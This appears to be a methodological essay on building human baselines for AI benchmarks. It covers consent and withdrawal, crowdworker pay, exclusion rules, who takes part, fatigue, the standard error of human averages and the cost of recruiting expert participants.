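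The Common Rule bars consent forms from making participants waive their legal rights, or even appear to. A confidentiality clause therefore needs rewording if a participant could reasonably read it as taking away her right to sue for negligence, even if it leaves that right intact.

Teams can also limit how much any one participant could leak. ARC Prize's participants completed an average of about nine of the 414 candidate games per session, so someone who attended only once could not have leaked much of the benchmark.

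### Withdrawal before and after publication

HHS guidance from 2010, which covers research that HHS conducts or supports, allows researchers to keep and analyse data they have already collected from people who withdraw, provided the analysis is part of the approved plan. Researchers may delete the data if asked, but under the guidance they do not have to. If someone leaves the paperwork study after answering 30 of her 50 questions, the team could count those 30 answers unless it has promised otherwise.

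Deleting participants' answers on request would also tend to raise the average score, because people who give up are probably more likely to have been struggling. A team that does this should report how many people asked for deletion.

Deleting a participant's data is much less effective after publication. The *REALITYTEST* researchers promise to remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying her identity, but they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and their open licence lets people share the written answers. Verification may be awkward because they never collected names. They also commit to not updating the dataset after release, which seems to conflict with the promise to remove entries.

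Gray praises ASL Citizen, a dataset of about 84,000 American Sign Language videos, for letting contributors withdraw their data at any time. This option is worth offering, although deleting a video does not change a model already trained on it.

Removing names makes withdrawal less necessary, but participants may still need the option. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within a few days, as Gray recounts, two *New York Times* reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. ARC Prize's replays are much safer, because moves on a coloured grid reveal little about the player. Written answers are closer to searches, since people may mention their jobs, families or health.

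Thorough anonymisation also makes it impossible for participants to withdraw their answers, because the team can no longer tell whose are whose. McKee advises researchers to explain in the consent form when withdrawal will stop being possible. The paperwork team could keep the list linking people to their answers for 30 days, delete answers on request during that time, then destroy the list and publish.

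### How the choice changes the sample

If researchers tell people that a study will compare them with AI, some will decline, and those who decline may differ from those who take part. People who distrust AI may be older, or work in jobs that it threatens, and either could affect scores on a test of everyday paperwork. In the *REALITYTEST* sample, between 64% and 91% of each language group used AI daily. The researchers attribute this to the kind of people who use Prolific. They also note that participants choose their own tasks, and a study that asks about experience with AI may attract people who have some.

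Withholding the study's purpose from participants avoids this bias but not the others. ARC Prize's participants still had to be free to visit a testing centre on a weekday, which may partly explain why so many were short of work.

A more open approach is to tell people about the AI comparison and count how many refuse. Suppose 120 people open the paperwork team's consent form, 20 leave after reading about the comparison, and the other 100 score 80% on average. If the 20 who left would have averaged 60%, the average for all 120 would have been about 77%. If they would have averaged 95%, it would have been 82.5%. A model that scored 88% would beat the average in either case, but one that scored 81% might not.

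## Paying crowdworkers and deciding whose answers count

Pay also affects who takes part in a study and how hard they try. The paperwork team's consent form offers £18.75 for about 75 minutes, or £15 an hour. If people need 100 minutes, that falls to £11.25 an hour. Another ten minutes spent finding the study and answering screening questions lowers it to about £10.20. The effective hourly wage is a person's total pay divided by all the time the study takes them, including unpaid screening, waiting and travel. It is a better guide to fairness than the advertised rate, which leaves out most of this unpaid time.

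### What people earn

For the ARC-AGI-3 sessions in San Francisco, ARC Prize paid participants a base of about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. A participant who solved three games in the 90-minute session earned about $145, or $97 an hour. If she also spent an hour travelling, she earned about $58 an hour. That is still far above any minimum wage in the United States, although part of the payment was compensation for coming to a testing centre on a weekday.

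Online studies pay much less. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. The previous minimum of £5 or $6.50 had been unchanged since 2014. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) paid the recommended £9, though to people who rated chatbots' advice rather than to a comparison group. The 50 people in the *M3-BENCH* baseline, recruited through Alibaba Cloud, received CNY 25 an hour, or roughly $3.50. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, paid players on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a base of $6 an hour plus bonuses that averaged another $6.

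These rates depend on the researchers' estimate of how long the work takes, which can be badly wrong. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked people on Prolific to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. It paid £3.80 for an estimated 30 minutes, or £7.60 an hour. The participants kept in the analysis took 51 minutes on average, so their base pay was about £4.50 an hour. Bonuses for correct answers raised it to about £5.20, below Prolific's current minimum.

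Prolific calculates a study's hourly rate from the median time people actually take, shows that rate to participants, and asks researchers to make up any shortfall from its minimum. It suspends the accounts of researchers who don't. Bonuses do not count towards the minimum, so the *GLEE* pay scheme would have fallen short of Prolific's current minimum despite averaging $12 an hour.

Basing pay on the median completion time keeps a few participants who take long breaks from distorting the calculation. But about half of participants take longer than the median, so if a study pays exactly the minimum hourly rate at that time, about half earn less than the minimum. These slower participants may include more older people and more people reading in a second language, who are especially important to include in a baseline of typical adults.

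### Whose minimum wage applies

Many AI researchers also have to follow a conference's pay rules. NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics* requires those who use crowdsourcing or contract work to respect "the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work is carried out", and its *Main Track Handbook* repeats the rule. The relevant region is therefore the worker's, not the researcher's. The rule matters because minimum-wage laws often do not cover crowdworkers, who usually count as self-employed.

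A researcher can follow a platform's pay rules and still fall short of this standard. Britain's minimum wage for adults is more than £12 an hour, which is above both Prolific's minimum and its recommended £9. The $8 minimum is above the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 but below the minimums in many states. China sets minimum wages region by region, so whether CNY 25 is enough depends on where each participant was.

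The rule is easy to follow for a study in one country, such as the paperwork team's, but a team that recruits worldwide has a harder choice. It could pay each person by local standards, as Appen, a company that supplies crowdworkers for AI training data, says it does. Appen claims to pay above the minimum wage in more than 130 countries. But two people who give the same answers then receive different amounts, which is hard to justify to the one who gets less.

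The team could instead pay everyone a single rate, high enough for the most expensive country on its list. This costs more, and the rate will be unusually attractive in poorer countries. If the team accepts whoever signs up first, people in those countries may fill most of the spots, so it would need a quota for each country.

Legal minimums are also a crude measure of what people need. WageIndicator Foundation's *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026) discusses a "living tariff", which sets base pay according to the local cost of living. This seems a better principle than the legal minimum, particularly where that minimum is very low or does not exist. However, a small research team would need someone else to keep the figures up to date.

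### Can pay be both too low and too high?

Critics of crowdwork worry mostly about exploitation. Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) reports that many researchers at American universities pay less than the federal minimum wage, and that a small group of near-professional workers completes most of the tasks. Some of these workers work from home because of illness, disability or caring duties, and many depend on the income for rent, food or healthcare. An older estimate from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts average pay on MTurk at about $3 an hour, with some tasks paying as little as one cent.

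Crowdworkers are often free to refuse a study and would often be worse off if it did not exist, but these usual defences of low pay would excuse almost any wage above zero. A person who needs money for food may rationally accept a bad offer, and the researcher can still afford to make a better one. For the paperwork team, paying £15 an hour instead of £6 costs an extra £1,125 before fees. Prolific has written that it does not intend to be participants' main source of income, but some people rely on such platforms, presumably regardless of what the company intends.

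Ethics boards have traditionally worried that high payments exert undue influence on people's decisions to take part. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2018) model this concern in *Attention and Selection Effects*. In their model, people who find it harder to learn what an offer involves respond more strongly to a higher payment and also decide on worse information. Raising the payment therefore increases the share of participants who do not understand the consequences well. The later version, *Who Opts In* (2022), reports experimental evidence of this change in who takes part.

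If a large fee leads participants to overlook what a test involves, the harm depends on what they miss. Someone who misjudges a test about gas bills loses 75 minutes and is paid for them, but someone who skims a warning about violent images might be disturbed by what she sees. Cutting the fee would not make the images less disturbing, and the people who still accepted would tend to be those who needed the money most. It is better to remove the images or check that people have understood the warning before they start.

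The ARC-AGI-3 panel is an awkward case because the pay was high, many participants were short of work, and the organisers withheld the study's purpose. The games were harmless, so the $130 fee is unlikely to have drawn anyone into danger. A smaller fee would not have helped anyone who objected to the undisclosed purpose.

The timing of payment can put more pressure on people than the amount. Prolific does not require researchers to pay participants who leave before the end. A tired participant an hour into the paperwork test could withdraw only by giving up the whole £18.75. *M3-BENCH* set rules for paying people who completed only part of the study, which was sensible because each person played 24 games twice, once with messages between players and once without. The paperwork team could instead pay £3.75 for each block of ten questions.

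For ordinary benchmark questions, low pay is the more serious of the two problems, and it also makes the baseline worse. Prolific cites a 2023 experiment by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik on Prolific and MTurk, in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference.

Aksoy and Nevo (2025) studied the lowest wage Prolific participants will accept. According to Prolific's summary, this wage correlates with people's attention span, demographics and economic preferences, so a study that pays too little attracts a narrower group. To avoid this, researchers would need to pay roughly $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 an hour for 30-minute ones. Both figures are above the $12 that Prolific recommends, and the second is twice its minimum. Most participants also wanted a higher hourly rate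 for longer studies, so a five-hour test could require even higher pay.

### Flat fees, piece rates and bonuses

Under a flat fee, a participant earns the same whether she thinks hard or clicks at random, so she earns more per hour by finishing faster. Pay per item also rewards speed, and gives people a reason to skip or abandon anything difficult. A bonus for correct answers rewards accuracy, but also rewards looking the answers up or asking a chatbot. Most studies combine a flat fee with a bonus.

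Bonuses for correct answers can be too small to have much effect. One study paid participants five pence for each correct answer on 20 hotel reviews. Someone who guessed could expect to get ten right and earn 50p. Participants got 64% right and earned about 64p, so their extra effort was worth 14p. A guesser who finished in 15 minutes would have made about £17 an hour, over three times what the careful participants made, if they passed the attention checks. Participants evidently tried anyway, but the bonus gave them little reason to.

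A bonus can also change the behaviour that a benchmark is meant to measure. In *GLEE*, human players earned more if they did better in the game, so giving way to the other side cost them real money. The *M3-BENCH* participants received pay for their time, so they lost only points by making a generous move. The best models outscored people on task outcomes in *M3-BENCH*, and some of the gap may reflect people being relaxed about points. Neither scheme is wrong, but a score from one should not be used in place of a score from the other.

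The experimental evidence on whether bonuses raise accuracy is mostly indirect. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) offered data-entry workers a choice between a piece rate and a randomly set fixed wage. He found both moral hazard (people produced less when their pay did not depend on output) and adverse selection (the fixed wage appealed more to less productive workers). Changing the pay scheme can therefore affect both how people work and who takes part. But data entry rewards steady effort, which may help less on a puzzle that someone can't solve.

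*GLEE* comes close to testing the effect of bonus size, since the average bonus was $3, $6 or $9 an hour in different versions of the games. However, the researchers also raised the sums of money in the game along with the bonus, from $100 to $10,000 to $1 million, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The experiment that Prolific cites varied the rate of pay, not a bonus for correct answers.

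The paperwork team could settle the matter for its own questions by offering a random half of its participants 20p for each correct answer. At 40 correct answers each, this would cost about £400. If the bonus group scored 84% and the other group 80%, the team should publish both figures. The higher score would be closer to what people can do when the result matters to them, and the lower one closer to how well they ordinarily read something like a gas bill.

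### Following an answer to the final average

Researchers can discard a person's answers at several points, starting before the study, when they filter the pool by past record. Filters that require a minimum number of past tasks exclude newcomers, however attentive they are. He et al. required an approval rate of at least 90% and more than 80 accepted submissions on Prolific. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022), a study of how people play simple economic games, required a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks on MTurk.

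Prolific requires researchers to pay people they screen out within a study, but the minimum is only £0.10 or $0.14. If the screening questions take two minutes, that is £3 an hour. Researchers owe nothing to people who run out of time, although they may send them a bonus.

Attention checks come in several forms. In the *GLEE* study, an instruction in the middle of the rules told players to type a code word into a box that looked like it was for questions. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) used three kinds of check. The first was based on logical statements. In the second, people rated their own attention from 1 to 10 and said whether they had made enough effort for the researchers to use their answers. Anyone who chose less than "strongly agree" on the effort question failed. The third identified people who had finished faster than they could have read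 the text at 200 words a minute.

The effort question seems a poor way to find careless people. A conscientious participant may think she could have tried harder and merely "agree", while a careless one has every reason to agree strongly. The time check is better in principle, but it assumes a cautious reading speed of 200 words a minute, so a quick reader could fail it. The economic-games study used a much lower threshold, removing only people who spent under 120 seconds on 24 games, or five seconds a game. Those people also tended to leave the final survey questions blank or fill them with nonsense, which is separate evidence of carelessness.

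Exclusion rates vary enormously:

| Study | People at the start | Removed | Share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity study | 424 | 4 | 1% | Failed an attention check |
| *General Social Agents* | 4,500 | 251 | 6% | Failed an attention check, ran out of time or gave an invalid answer |
| *GLEE* | 4,652 | 1,247 | 27% | Failed the code-word check or a final quiz |
| He and colleagues | 324 | 90 | 28% | Failed any attention check |

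In *General Social Agents* (2025), which used human play to test how well AI models predict people's choices, each participant faced one very simple check and played one game. A much longer study by He et al. removed anyone who failed even one check. Under that rule, if an attentive person has a 3% chance of missing any given check, a study with one check would wrongly remove 3% of its attentive participants, and a study with six would remove about 17%. Long tests tend to need more checks, so they wrongly remove more people.

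*GLEE* was particularly strict. Of the 1,247 people it removed, 412 failed the code-word check before playing. The other 835 played a whole game and then incorrectly answered a question about its technical details. They received no completion code and therefore no pay, so about one in five of those who finished a game earned nothing. The study cost $2,245 for 3,405 accepted players, or about 66 cents each. Paying the 835 at the same average rate would have cost about $550.

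Failing a quiz is also weak evidence that someone wasn't paying attention. A player can follow a game and then forget a detail of the rules, and this will happen more often to people with weaker memories or weaker English. The researchers deleted these games from their database, so nobody can check whether the excluded players did worse than the rest.

Excluding participants can change the human average substantially. In the paperwork study, the 96 people left after the first exclusions scored 80% on average. If a stricter rule removed another 24 people who averaged 68%, the average for the remaining 72 would rise to 84%. A model that scored 82% would then fall below the human average instead of above it, even though no answers had changed. The stricter rule is an improvement if those 24 people were clicking at random, but if they were tired or found the questions hard, it removes some of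 the human performance the team set out to measure.

Evaluations seldom exclude invalid answers from models the way they exclude those from people. *M3-BENCH* by default gives a model zero for any episode where its output breaks the required format. *General Social Agents* dropped people who chose a number that was out of range or not whole. There is a good reason for each rule, but a benchmark that drops invalid human answers and counts invalid model answers as failures will make people look better by comparison. It should either count both kinds of invalid answer as failures or drop them both.

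Deciding on exclusions in advance prevents some of these problems. *General Social Agents* registered its exclusion rules before collecting any human data, so the researchers could not adjust them after seeing the results. A team can also keep the excluded answers and report the average with and without them at no extra cost.

Whether to use someone's answers and whether to pay them are separate decisions. He and colleagues report that they paid all participants £3.80 but left 90 of them out of the analysis. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020), a study of animated characters, set two levels of pay so that people suspected of cheating would still get something, partly because the researchers wanted to use their data too. The full payment was about $9 for 20 minutes, to match the cinema voucher they gave participants in the laboratory.

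Prolific expects researchers to pay everyone who completes a study and to reject people only on specified grounds. These can include failed attention checks and exceptionally fast completion, each subject to conditions. If a researcher does not act on a submission for 21 days, Prolific automatically approves it and pays the participant. Rejected participants lose their fee, and their lower approval rate can exclude them from later studies that filter by it. One researcher's badly written attention check can therefore change who takes part in another researcher's human baseline.

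### Who is in the pool

The people in a particular study are easier to describe than a platform's whole membership. For *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 people from Prolific to play short versions of popular computer and phone games. Their mean age was 38.8, and 58 were men, 46 were women and two were non-binary. The 234 people whom He and colleagues kept had a mean age of 39 and were also split almost evenly between men and women.

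Older people are probably scarce among these crowdworkers, even though the average age looks typical. In the hotel-review study, the mean age was 39 and the standard deviation was 13 years, so a 65-year-old was two standard deviations above the mean. If ages roughly followed a bell curve, only 2% or 3% of participants were older than 65, compared with more than a fifth of British adults. The missing older people might well score differently on a test of bus timetables and pill leaflets.

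Country matters too, and the mix varies by platform. In an older estimate from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, about 75% of MTurk workers were in the United States and 16% in India, while *REALITYTEST* recruited people in 49 countries through Prolific. A platform's overall mix is a poor guide to any particular sample, because researchers choose the countries and languages they recruit from. Schooling probably matters more for a reading test, and it can't be inferred from age and country. The paperwork team should ask about education and reserve places for people who left school early, even if those places take longer to fill.

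The least visible difference between crowdworkers and the public is experience with studies. If a small group of near-professionals completes most tasks, a typical answer comes from someone who has seen many puzzles, consent forms and attention checks. Requiring workers to have 80 or 100 earlier submissions makes this more likely. Such people may be quicker and more careful than the public, which would raise the human score. Their experience is a particular problem for benchmarks meant to measure how people handle something new.

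Online pools include people a testing centre would miss, such as those who cannot easily leave home because of illness or caring duties.

The choice of participants matters more when the gap between people and models is small. In the *AI GAMESTORE* study, about ten people played each of the 100 games, and the best of the seven models tested reached 8.5% of the median human score. Replacing some 39-year-olds with 70-year-olds probably wouldn't close that gap. But if a model and the human average were two points apart, adding a few older participants could change which is ahead.

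## How much testing one person can bear

Even a well-paid participant gets tired. *AwarenessBench*, a test of how well models understand themselves, other people and their situation, contains 14,381 items. The researchers gave their human participants 153 questions and told them to expect three to five hours of work. At that pace, the whole benchmark would take one person 280 to 470 hours, or seven to twelve working weeks.

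People will sometimes do much more than five hours. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 unpaid volunteers each spent about 60 hours rating 620 answers by AI models. They were graders rather than a comparison group, and few members of the public would do the same. At the paperwork team's rate of £15 an hour, the volunteers' time would have cost £42,300.

Most teams therefore test people on a sample of the questions, divide the questions among them, or do both. *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, had five people each answer the same 300 randomly chosen questions. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of knowledge of British public health guidance, used 600 questions and divided them at random among five people. This covered twice as many questions with less than half the work. But only one person answered each question, so nobody can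 tell whether a wrong answer means that the question was hard or that the person knew little.

With more participants, researchers can divide the questions among them and still get several answers to each. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) split 160 questions into four blocks of 40, with 28 to 32 people answering each. The average participant finished in about nine minutes.

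### How precise the human average is

The uncertainty in a human average has three parts. People differ in ability, questions differ in difficulty, and some noise is left over, such as slips, lucky guesses, and questions that happen to suit one person. If the team assigns questions at random and spreads them evenly, then approximately:

SE² = (SD of people)² / P + (SD of questions)² / Q + (SD of noise)² / N

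SE is the standard error, roughly how far the average would typically be from the true value if the team drew new people and new questions. SD is the standard deviation, P is the number of people, Q is the number of different questions, and N is the number of answers.

Suppose the standard deviation between people is 8 points. With three participants, the part of the standard error due to people is 8/√3, or 4.6 points. With 100 participants, it is 0.8 points. For the paperwork test, suppose also that the standard deviation between questions is 20 points and the average score is 80%. The remaining noise is then about 34 points per answer.

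| Design | Answers | Due to people | Due to questions | Due to noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people answer all 500 questions | 1,500 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 people answer all 500 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 people answer the same 50 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 people share all 500, 50 each | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared parts. The last three designs need the same number of answers, but sharing the questions among 100 people gives less than half the error of either alternative. The 95% margin with 100 people is about 2.5 points either way, compared with more than nine points with three people.

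Extra people cannot make up for too few questions. If a million people answered the same 50 questions, the 2.8 points due to questions would remain. *Power contours* (2019), a paper on designing psychology experiments, makes the same point about studies that use different material on each trial. The reverse is also true. In a parallel case with AI models as judges, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that two judges with 30 items did better on three of four benchmarks than one judge could with any number of items. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) found that spreading the ratings over several models and prompts improved reliability most, and rerunning the same model with the same prompt improved it least.

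The error due to the choice of questions matters less if the model and the people answer the same ones, but it cancels only to the extent that both find the same questions hard. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, 30 adults answered 60 questions and the models answered 300, including those 60. The researchers sensibly used the shared questions to compare which ones people and models found difficult.

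Small differences between model and human scores need careful interpretation. On the *AwarenessBench* questions given to people, the best model scored 66.8 and the 12 engineers averaged 66.7. *AwarenessBench* describes the best model as surpassing the human averages. If the standard deviation of the engineers' scores is 8 points, the standard error from the human sample alone is 2.3 points, so a lead of 0.1 is no evidence that the model is better. The human scores also include 100% on two skills, which the researchers filled in because all three people in a pilot had answered every question correctly.

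Results from a small group can also look more precise than they are. The five *PsycheMME* participants scored between 84.3% and 86.7%, which implies that the choice of participants adds an error of only half a percentage point. That is reassuring about people like those five, but scores would probably vary more in a broader group.

### HumanVQA: the same questions under four conditions

The formula covers only chance variation in the sample. Kang and colleagues showed that the conditions of the test can matter much more. They first audited the papers behind 101 benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for the people tested, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that readers can't reconstruct what the participants did, though the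 original studies may have been careful.

They then took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks and reduced each question's options to the right answer and one wrong one. They varied whether people saw the image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and whether people read the question before or after the image.

| Condition | Image | Question first shown | Human accuracy online |
|---|---|---|---|
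| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | No time limit | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | No time limit | Before the image | 81.0% |

In all, 153 people gave 35,136 answers. The main experiment had 100 participants from Prolific and 20 in a laboratory. Each answered 240 questions in eight blocks of 30 and rated their workload after every block. The other 33 took part in a follow-up with the original answer options. Kang and colleagues divided the questions among 96 versions of the online session, so each question received four to nine online answers in each condition.

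People were 14 points more accurate in guided search, when they had time and knew the question, than after a glimpse. The gap was largest on RealWorldQA, at 24 points. The 95% margin around the guided-search average was only about 1.5 points, whether the researchers resampled the people or the questions. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people's accuracy after a glimpse and six beat their accuracy in guided search, so whether seven models ranked above or below people depended on which condition was used.

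Guided search is the fairest standard for most comparisons, since a model usually receives the question and image together, without time pressure. Kang and colleagues recommend it but do not treat it as the limit of human ability, because people could not zoom in on small details.

Guided-search accuracy also depended on the answer format. On 192 questions, it fell from 73.6% with two options to 57.8% with the original options. Most of this drop occurred because guesses are right half the time with two options but only about a quarter of the time with the original ones.

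Participants rated the glimpse as the most demanding condition, and their reported workload fell as accuracy rose. Giving people time therefore made the task less demanding and improved their answers. It also added little to the session, because people who could look as long as they liked typically took under three seconds per question, or about 11 minutes over 240 questions.

### Fatigue, practice and breaks

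Some participants do not finish long sessions. In Kang and colleagues' study, 153 people started the online part. The researchers rejected 33 of them, or 22%, for not finishing within 140 minutes, and excluded another 20 who belonged to a pilot. If the 33 would have scored ten points below everyone else, including them would have lowered the human average by about two points, which is more than the margin of error from sampling.

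Among people who finish, the evidence on fatigue is mixed. In *Beyond Literacy*, Falessi, Golia and colleagues (2026) asked 1,083 people four questions about each of eight charts, in a survey designed to take about an hour. The charts appeared in random order, so the last chart was no harder on average than the first. As the survey went on, people got worse at naming the chart type but read information from the charts about as well. Falessi and colleagues suggest that fatigue or falling motivation affects recall of technical terms more than chart reading. The format may also have contributed, because people had to type the name but could click on an answer to the reading question.

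*Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue* found no such decline among university students whose exams took 125 minutes on average. On two exams they did equally well on the first 50 questions and the second 50, and on another they improved from 74% to 79%. The later questions may have been easier, and students, unlike crowdworkers, have grades to worry about. Still, this is evidence that scores need not fall after an hour.

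Practice can raise scores during a session, which offsets fatigue. Someone's tenth bus timetable may be easier than her first because she has learned where to look. If practice adds three points and fatigue removes three, her score will stay flat and neither effect will be visible. Warm-up questions reduce the effect of practice, and Kang and colleagues gave people 16 in their follow-up. In the main experiment they also varied the order of the blocks, which keeps fatigue from lowering the score in one viewing condition more than in the others, although it can still lower all four.

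The paperwork team could measure the combined effect at no extra cost by shuffling the questions for each person and comparing everyone's first 25 answers with their last 25. With 100 people, it would have a good chance of detecting a fall of about three points.

Breaks are worth offering simply because they make long sessions more bearable, but their effect on scores is less certain. *When to Take a Break* cites a meta-analysis in which breaks preserved people's energy and reduced fatigue. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* reports that breaks of five to ten minutes, with food, light exercise or mindfulness, improved speed and accuracy in several settings. But in *Is scenery mandatory for restoration?*, 47 people showed no measurable change on five cognitive tasks after a break, possibly because the tasks were too easy to reveal fatigue.

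Breaks also have to be practical. *AwarenessBench* advised people to rest every 60 to 90 minutes, but its questionnaire did not save progress automatically, so anyone who stopped partway through a section risked losing their answers. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), a study of how people understand code, enforced a short pause after every two pieces of code and a longer one at the midpoint. Its sessions lasted at most 90 minutes, the same length as ARC Prize's, and most people finished within 70.

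### Ways to lighten the load

School testing has long had the same problem. Gonzalez and Rutkowski describe matrix sampling, in which each student answers only a fraction of the questions, so that an assessment can cover a whole subject without overburdening anyone. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) uses this method. In the National Center for Education Statistics' *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design*, 16 equivalent groups of students each take a different booklet. Each block of questions appears equally often in the first and second position, which spreads the effects of fatigue and practice evenly.

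Matrix sampling provides less detail about individuals. The Michigan Assessment Consortium advises against it for anyone who needs a detailed profile of one student. The loss also affects AI comparisons, because Burnell and colleagues want to report the percentage of people a model outperforms. Suppose people's true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that scores 88% outperforms 84% of them. If each person answers only 50 questions, luck spreads their scores more widely, and the model appears to outperform about 79%. The group average is still reliable, but the percentile needs a correction or longer tests.

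Adaptive testing is better suited to measuring individuals. The computer chooses each question according to the person's earlier answers, which requires an estimate of how difficult every question is. Falessi and colleagues used the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

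The questions ranged in difficulty from −2.38 to 2.36. A person with an ability of 0 would have a 92% chance of answering the easiest one correctly and a 9% chance on the hardest. Because her answers to those two would be largely predictable, an adaptive test would mostly give her questions nearer the middle.

The drawback is that people answer different questions, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for them, so their raw percentages mean little. Somebody also has to answer all the questions beforehand so that researchers can estimate their difficulty. And a scale built from people's answers may not fit models. Kang and colleagues found 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly under guided search. The 11 strongest models all solved only 261 of these, but there were just two that nine or more of the models failed. The models' mistakes were scattered over questions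 that people found easy, and a single difficulty scale would not predict them well. For a group average, dividing the questions among people is simpler and loses less.

A short form is a fixed, smaller version of a test. Everyone answers the same questions, so their scores are easy to compare, but the result depends on how well those questions represent the rest. *AwarenessBench* sampled questions across levels of difficulty, measured by how often models failed, and favoured a selection that preserved the pattern of model scores. The short form reached a correlation of 0.87 with the full benchmark, which supports using it for models. This provides little evidence about whether people would score the same on both versions. Testing that would require some people to answer questions from outside the short form.

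Short forms also leak more easily, because every participant sees all the questions. The National Academies' *Designing a Market Basket for NAEP* (2000) discusses releasing some versions to the public and keeping others secure. AI researchers could do the same if they check that the versions are equally hard.

### Can a study be too small to be worth doing?

Short sessions reduce the burden on each participant, but a study that is too small to answer its question still wastes their time. *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter, warns that small samples can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a treatment does not work. Researchers evaluating AI make the equivalent mistake if they find no clear difference between a model and three people and conclude that the model has reached human level.

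In the paperwork test, dividing the questions among more people would shorten each person's session and make the result more precise. If three people each answered all 500 questions, they would work 12.5 hours each, or 37.5 hours in total, and the standard error would be 4.8 points. If 30 people answered 50 questions each, the total would still be 37.5 hours, but each person would work only 75 minutes and the standard error would be 1.9 points.

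Recruiting more people takes more time, because each person has to read the consent form and learn the task. At ten minutes each, that is five hours for 30 people and half an hour for three. The extra four and a half hours seem worthwhile for the paperwork team. The online tool that accompanies *Power contours* can include a fixed overhead per participant when it looks for the best balance between people and trials.

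The number of answers needed depends on the difference the team hopes to detect. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the researchers estimated this number by simulation before collecting data, using results from an earlier study in which AI alone scored 87.7%, people alone 80.6%, and people working with AI 89.3%. They found that 250 samples, the smallest number they tried, gave at least a 90% chance of detecting the difference between people and AI. They needed 1,500 for the same chance of detecting the smaller advantage of people working with AI over AI alone. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting framework, calls for researchers to justify their sample size and state the smallest effect they could detect, and ethics reviewers could usefully ask for the same.

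Some teams instead keep recruiting until the average settles. *PICon* (2026) interviewed people as a baseline for AI characters, recruiting in five waves and stopping at 63 participants. From the second wave, when it had 30 people, every average stayed within roughly one standard error of its final value. It also found no significant difference between the cumulative results from one wave to the next, but this is weak evidence because those results came from mostly the same people. Participants were recruited through chains of acquaintances. If people recruited this way are too alike, an average can settle quickly on the wrong value, and adding more of the same kind of participant would not correct it.

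A small study can still be worthwhile if its question is modest. According to *StateSight*, its 30 participants show whether people can make sense of the test, not how able the population is. Ten people per game were probably enough for *AI GAMESTORE* because even the best model was far behind the human players. Publishing individual answers, as Kang and colleagues plan to do, also lets later researchers combine small studies. But these points don't justify asking three people for 12 hours each when 30 could share the work. The problem is harder when 30 suitable people do not exist or a single task takes days.

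## Experts, long tasks and employers' confidential work

Suppose the paperwork team adds a harder section to its benchmark. Each new task is to write a repayment plan from a household's folder of unpaid bills, loan agreements and court letters. The team now needs debt advisers as its expert participants, and one adviser takes a full day to write a good plan. The team can't split the folder among 100 people on Prolific, because whoever writes the plan has to read everything.

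### Why experts are hard to recruit

A narrow field may have only a few dozen suitable people in the country. The team will probably have asked several of them to write or check the questions, which rules them out as participants. In hazardous fields, the test may be too dangerous to give to anyone.

Experts' time is expensive because they give up a day's income or a day's leave for each day they spend on a test. Undue influence is less of a worry than with crowdworkers who are short of money, because a fee that only replaces an expert's usual earnings gives her little reason to accept conditions she dislikes.

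An expert's employer may also object. Many employment contracts restrict outside work, and a firm may not want its staff to help an AI company whose product could compete with it. An employer that agrees may ask to see the results, which makes taking part riskier for the employee. The easiest experts to recruit are therefore freelancers, academics, retired people and people between jobs. They may be better or worse than experts who are too busy to take part, and the team can't easily tell which. Some software developers also refuse to take part if they have to work without AI.

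It can also be unclear who counts as an expert. A licence, a doctorate or ten years in the job is easy to check, but is only indirect evidence that a person can do the evaluation task.

### What long tasks cost

The cost of expert participants is roughly:

Cost = tasks × attempts per task × hours per attempt × hourly rate

Suppose the team has 20 tasks, wants three attempts at each, and pays $100 an hour. The table compares tasks that take a day with tasks that take 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

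| | 8-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $800 | $16,000 |
| Expert hours for all 60 attempts | 480 | 9,600 |
| Cost of all 60 attempts | $48,000 | $960,000 |
| Time for one person working 40 hours a week | 12 weeks | 240 weeks |

These figures cover all attempts, including failed ones. If the team needs three successful attempts per task and half of all attempts fail, it has to pay for twice as many. The month-long tasks would then cost $1.92 million, assuming that failures take as long as successes.

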